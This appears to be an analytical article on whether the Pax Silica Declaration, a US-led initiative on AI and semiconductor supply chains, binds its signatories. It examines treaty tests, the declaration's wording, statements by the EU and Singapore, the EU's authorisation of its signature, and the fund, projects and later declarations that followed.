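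Bertrand, a critic of the initiative, also reads the declaration as a plan to shut out China, but he bases this reading on the phrases "non-market practices" and "unfair dumping". Both are in the text that Japan and Australia posted.

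## Whether the declaration binds its signatories

The declaration creates no legal obligations. Singapore and the European Commission have both said so, and the wording supports that reading. The declaration's practical force is harder to judge, because American officials have since announced a fund, several projects and two further statements under the name Pax Silica.

### The tests for a treaty

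The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty, in essence, as a written agreement that its parties intend international law to govern, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude one. The judges relied on the wording of the minutes, which listed commitments the ministers had accepted. A document called a "declaration" could therefore also be binding.

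The table applies the usual tests to the published text, using the Government of Lithuania's copy.

| Test | Typical treaty | The declaration | Weight of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to be bound | "The Parties agree" | "We", with no "Parties" and no "agree" | Strong |
| Verbs of obligation | "shall" | No "shall"; the nearest is "will endeavor" | Strong |
| Entry into force | A date or a number of ratifications | No clause | Weak: a treaty can take effect on signature |
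| Dispute settlement | Arbitration or a court | No clause | Weak: many treaties have none |
| Withdrawal | A notice period | No clause | Weak: the Vienna Convention has default rules |

Each of the last three gaps would be weak evidence on its own, but together with the verbs, they make it very hard to read the text as a treaty.

The declaration uses the word "commitment" twice, which is the best argument that it is binding, but no court could tell whether a government had kept either commitment. The signatories affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and at the end they mention another to "a more prosperous future". The State Department's regulations on international agreements have long used a similar phrase, a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", as an example of wording too vague to bind.

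### Ranking the verbs

The declaration's eighteen sentences can be ranked by how much a government would have to do to live up to them.

| Level | Verbs | Sentences | What would contradict them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opinion | "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "understand" | 10 | Publicly taking the opposite view |
| 2. Approval | "declare" a vision, "encourage", "support" | 3 | Working against the thing approved of |
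| 3. Aim | "seek", "pursue" | 3 | Abandoning the aim |
| 4. Plan or effort | "intend", "will endeavor" | 2 | Never having had the plan, or making no effort |

"Will endeavor" is the declaration's strongest commitment because it is the only verb that promises future conduct. "Intend" describes a plan, which a government can change without breaking its word. In a treaty, "shall endeavour" would create a legal duty to try, but not to succeed.

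The declaration uses "will endeavor" in its promise to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. Suppose an Indian company applied for a licence to import 20,000 advanced American processors and the US government refused. To claim a breach, India's diplomats would have to show that the company, or India itself, was a "trusted partner", a term the declaration does not define, and that access to the full stack includes this model of processor in this quantity. American officials could answer that they had endeavoured to provide access by reviewing the application properly and offering an older model. The declaration also sets no deadline for providing access.

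The US government would clearly contradict the sentence only if it did something extreme, such as rejecting every signatory's applications without reading them. Even that would break a political promise, not a legal one. India could protest or lose interest in Pax Silica, but it could not claim compensation under the declaration.

A binding version might read: "Each Party shall decide on a licence application from another Party's company within 90 days." A Party that missed the deadline would then be in breach, regardless of who was trusted or how hard its officials had tried.

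### What governments have said

Two days after the summit, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information called the text a "non-binding Pax Silica Declaration". This is good evidence that the signatories shared that understanding, since a Singaporean official had just signed the declaration and no other launch signatory is known to have objected.

The British government has commented on funding for Pax Silica but is not known to have commented on the declaration's legal status. In January 2026 the Labour MP Liam Byrne asked in a written question whether the government planned to support and fund Pax Silica. According to Howell, who opposes British membership, the Foreign Office replied that the UK had signed the declaration but that "no financial contribution has been made". Signing therefore required no upfront payment, but the reply does not rule out later spending.

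The most detailed statement came from the European Commission, which had to persuade the EU's member states to let it sign. It told them that the declaration was "not legally binding" and that cooperation would leave the EU's regulatory autonomy intact, according to *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* by Agence Europe, a Brussels news service that saw the Commission's document. It said participation would also not affect the EU's rules on export controls and foreign investment screening, or the division of powers between the EU and its members. The Commission had asked the US government about the nature of the initiative before writing this, so Washington presumably did not claim the text was binding.

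The European Commission expected little from the declaration itself. It was joining on the understanding that the EU-US Joint Statement of August 2025 guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips, and it planned to ask Washington to confirm that guarantee rather than rely on the declaration's own promise of access. The Commission used warmer language in public, announcing in June that by signing it was "committing to working with global partners".

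### How the EU authorised its signature

The Council, where the EU's governments meet, normally takes one decision to sign a treaty and another to conclude it, which gives the EU's final consent to be bound. Many treaties also need the European Parliament's consent. A non-binding text requires much less, but the Commission still needs the Council's approval, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission could not sign even a non-binding document with Switzerland on its own authority.

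The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2026) for early June shows both routes. It has separate entries for signing and concluding an agreement with Andorra and San Marino, and the entry for conclusion includes a request for the Parliament's consent. Pax Silica has a single entry, "Authorisation to sign a non-binding instrument", among the items that the member states' ambassadors approved without discussion on 3 June. The EU's classification is therefore documented in the official record as well as in the Commission's assurances.

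Getting that far took more than two months. On 27 March the ambassadors failed to authorise negotiations, and sources quoted in Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* said that France would have voted against. France disputed that it was alone. Its representatives said that seven other countries also wanted clarification and objected to an American refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026). Lithuania's copy has the same wording as Japan's, which would fit with a text that was not open to negotiation.

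France wanted the Council to have a clear steering role and asked how Pax Silica would fit with the G7's work and a separate agreement on critical materials. France and other countries also wanted a firmer reference to European unity, since some feared that the United States would try to divide the member states. The Commission promised to report to the Council regularly and ask for its guidance. It also obtained American assurances that Pax Silica would not replace the G7's work.

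France presented the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, and critics feared that signing would lock Europe into an export-control regime designed in Washington. The declaration cannot legally do that, and the Commission's statement specifically protects European export controls. But European companies need American chips whatever the EU signs. The US government can use that dependence to press for tighter controls, and a non-binding text does not protect Europe from such pressure.

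### Reporting to Congress

American law distinguishes binding international agreements from political ones. Section 112b of title 1 of the US Code requires the Secretary of State to report binding agreements to Congress. In 2022, Congress extended this duty to "qualifying non-binding instruments", which include those that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. The State Department has to send Congress the texts in monthly reports and also publish them.

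The Pax Silica Declaration looks like an obvious candidate for reporting, since the State Department could hardly argue that the founding text of its flagship effort was insignificant. It is unclear whether the department reported it, because none of the governments and analysts who have discussed the declaration's status mentions a report. The report covering December 2025 would be the place to check.

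A report to Congress would confirm that the department classed the declaration as non-binding. If the department failed to report it, it would have neglected a duty to Congress, but the declaration would still not be a treaty. The declaration did not need the Senate's approval, so a later president could abandon it without anyone's consent.

### The argument over practical force

Helberg has presented the declaration as the start of a working programme. "This commits us to a process", he said in remarks quoted by Harici, a Turkish outlet. He listed export controls, investment screening and dumping as the subjects of that process. At the Hudson Institute in January 2026, he divided the work into membership, policy and projects, and promised working groups that would avoid "dialogue for the sake of dialogue".

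The best reason to take Helberg seriously is that private companies own most of the supply chain, so governments can't get a refinery built simply by signing a treaty. He planned to begin with pilot projects between two or a few countries and extend the ones that worked. A loose text suits that method, because Singapore can join a port project without Sweden's agreement. When asked what the members had signed up for, though, he mainly described conversations they still needed to have, and admitted that there was "still a long ways to go".

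The Elcano Royal Institute's analysts call the declaration a "non-binding declaration of intent" that introduces no new semiconductor policy. Their best argument is that the instruments that matter in this industry already existed: American export controls, the matching Dutch and Japanese restrictions, and mining agreements with countries such as Australia. The declaration neither created nor removed any of them, so the rules on whether a company could ship a machine to China were the same on 13 December 2025 as on 11 December.

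Writing for CEPA, Cytera found the commitments vague and asked for clear responsibilities and specific, coordinated projects. He also quoted Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, who objected that Washington wanted partners to coordinate their export controls while it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. Chavez called this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The objection is strong because a non-binding text restrains the most powerful member least.

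The Atlantic Council takes a position between the two. It sees something new in an initiative that covers minerals, energy, chips and networks together. Earlier American schemes handled each layer separately, so a country could be a preferred partner for one and a lesser one for another. The Council also reports that signatories will get "concierge" help with buying American AI products. This would be a real benefit of joining, but it helps customers through the existing system without giving them a right to chips.

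### What has followed

The record since then supports Helberg on membership and partly on policy. On projects, the critics have the better case so far.

| Later step | What it rests on | State of play | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund, $250 million | US foreign-aid budget | Announced in March 2026; no confirmed spending | Not on other signatories |
| Philippine economic security zone | Arrangements with the Philippines | Still a proposal in November 2026 | Depends on the final terms |
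| Cargo-verification grant, up to $50 million | US grant competition | No confirmed award by mid-November 2026 | Only on the State Department and the recipient, once signed |
| AI Opportunity Statement | Its own text | 35 signatories | Apparently not |
| San Francisco Declaration | Its own text | Ten signatories; five working groups proposed | No |

The State Department announced on 26 March that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to the fund, for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. It hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would contribute more. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal agencies, could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Some money may be coming from elsewhere, since the Atlantic Council reports that at least three members have made funding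 commitments through their sovereign wealth funds, though these are also not evidence of completed investments.

The cargo project has got a little further. Helberg promoted it in June as a platform that would "transform how trusted partners move critical goods", The National (2026) reported. Approved shippers would get faster processing, while software checked their cargo and assessed its risk. On 12 August the State Department invited applications for a system called Silicon Highway, starting in Panama, and the competition closed eight days later. It allowed for up to three awards of at most $50 million each, but the public listing put the programme's total funding at $0. Bureaucracy Times did not treat this as proof that the money was missing. By 17 November it had found no confirmed recipient or start of operations, though that does not prove there was none.

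An award would be a grant agreement under American law, legally binding on the department and the recipient. It would impose no duties on Japan or Australia. Panama's customs service would still decide on cargo under Panamanian law and any agreement its government made with the United States.

The planned zone in the Philippines has attracted the most opposition. In May, Howell wrote that the United States was already building a 4,000-acre "tech city" there and raised the possibility of American sovereignty over it. The claim about construction was premature. In mid-November, when tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the hub, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) still described it as proposed. The declaration contains nothing about land or jurisdiction, so the Philippine government did not concede either by signing it. Any American rights over the site would need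 a separate legal basis.

The AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 is also separate from the declaration. It is about wider access to AI and digital infrastructure, according to ITIF, and MLex reports that its signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation. By August it had ten more signatories than the declaration, so at least ten governments had signed only the statement. Signing one does not commit a government to the other, so a government that wants both secure supply chains and strict AI laws could sign only the declaration.

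The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November is the best evidence for Helberg's view because it supplies the shared definitions he called for in January. According to Radar Digital, sensitive technology covers software, materials, components and know-how, and critical infrastructure includes energy, transport and communications networks. The five proposed working groups would cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.

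The declaration is a political text. According to Radar Digital, it creates no automatic tariffs or trade bans and no treaty-like obligations. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times and Euronews, reports that the signatories have not drawn up a common list of controlled technologies. Without such a list, each government still decides for itself what a company may export.

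The EU's absence from the San Francisco signing also shows that the 2025 declaration did not oblige its signatories to sign the new text. The Commission had signed the 2025 declaration in June, but it needed new authorisation from the member states, who did not finish in time for the ceremony. Some of them thought the new definitions were too broad and would give Washington too much discretion. The Commission also asked for an explanation of the term "Super Intelligence", which the Trump administration uses for AI, and a footnote in the final text says that for some participants it means artificial intelligence. US officials expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, all signatories of the 2025 declaration, to sign later that week.
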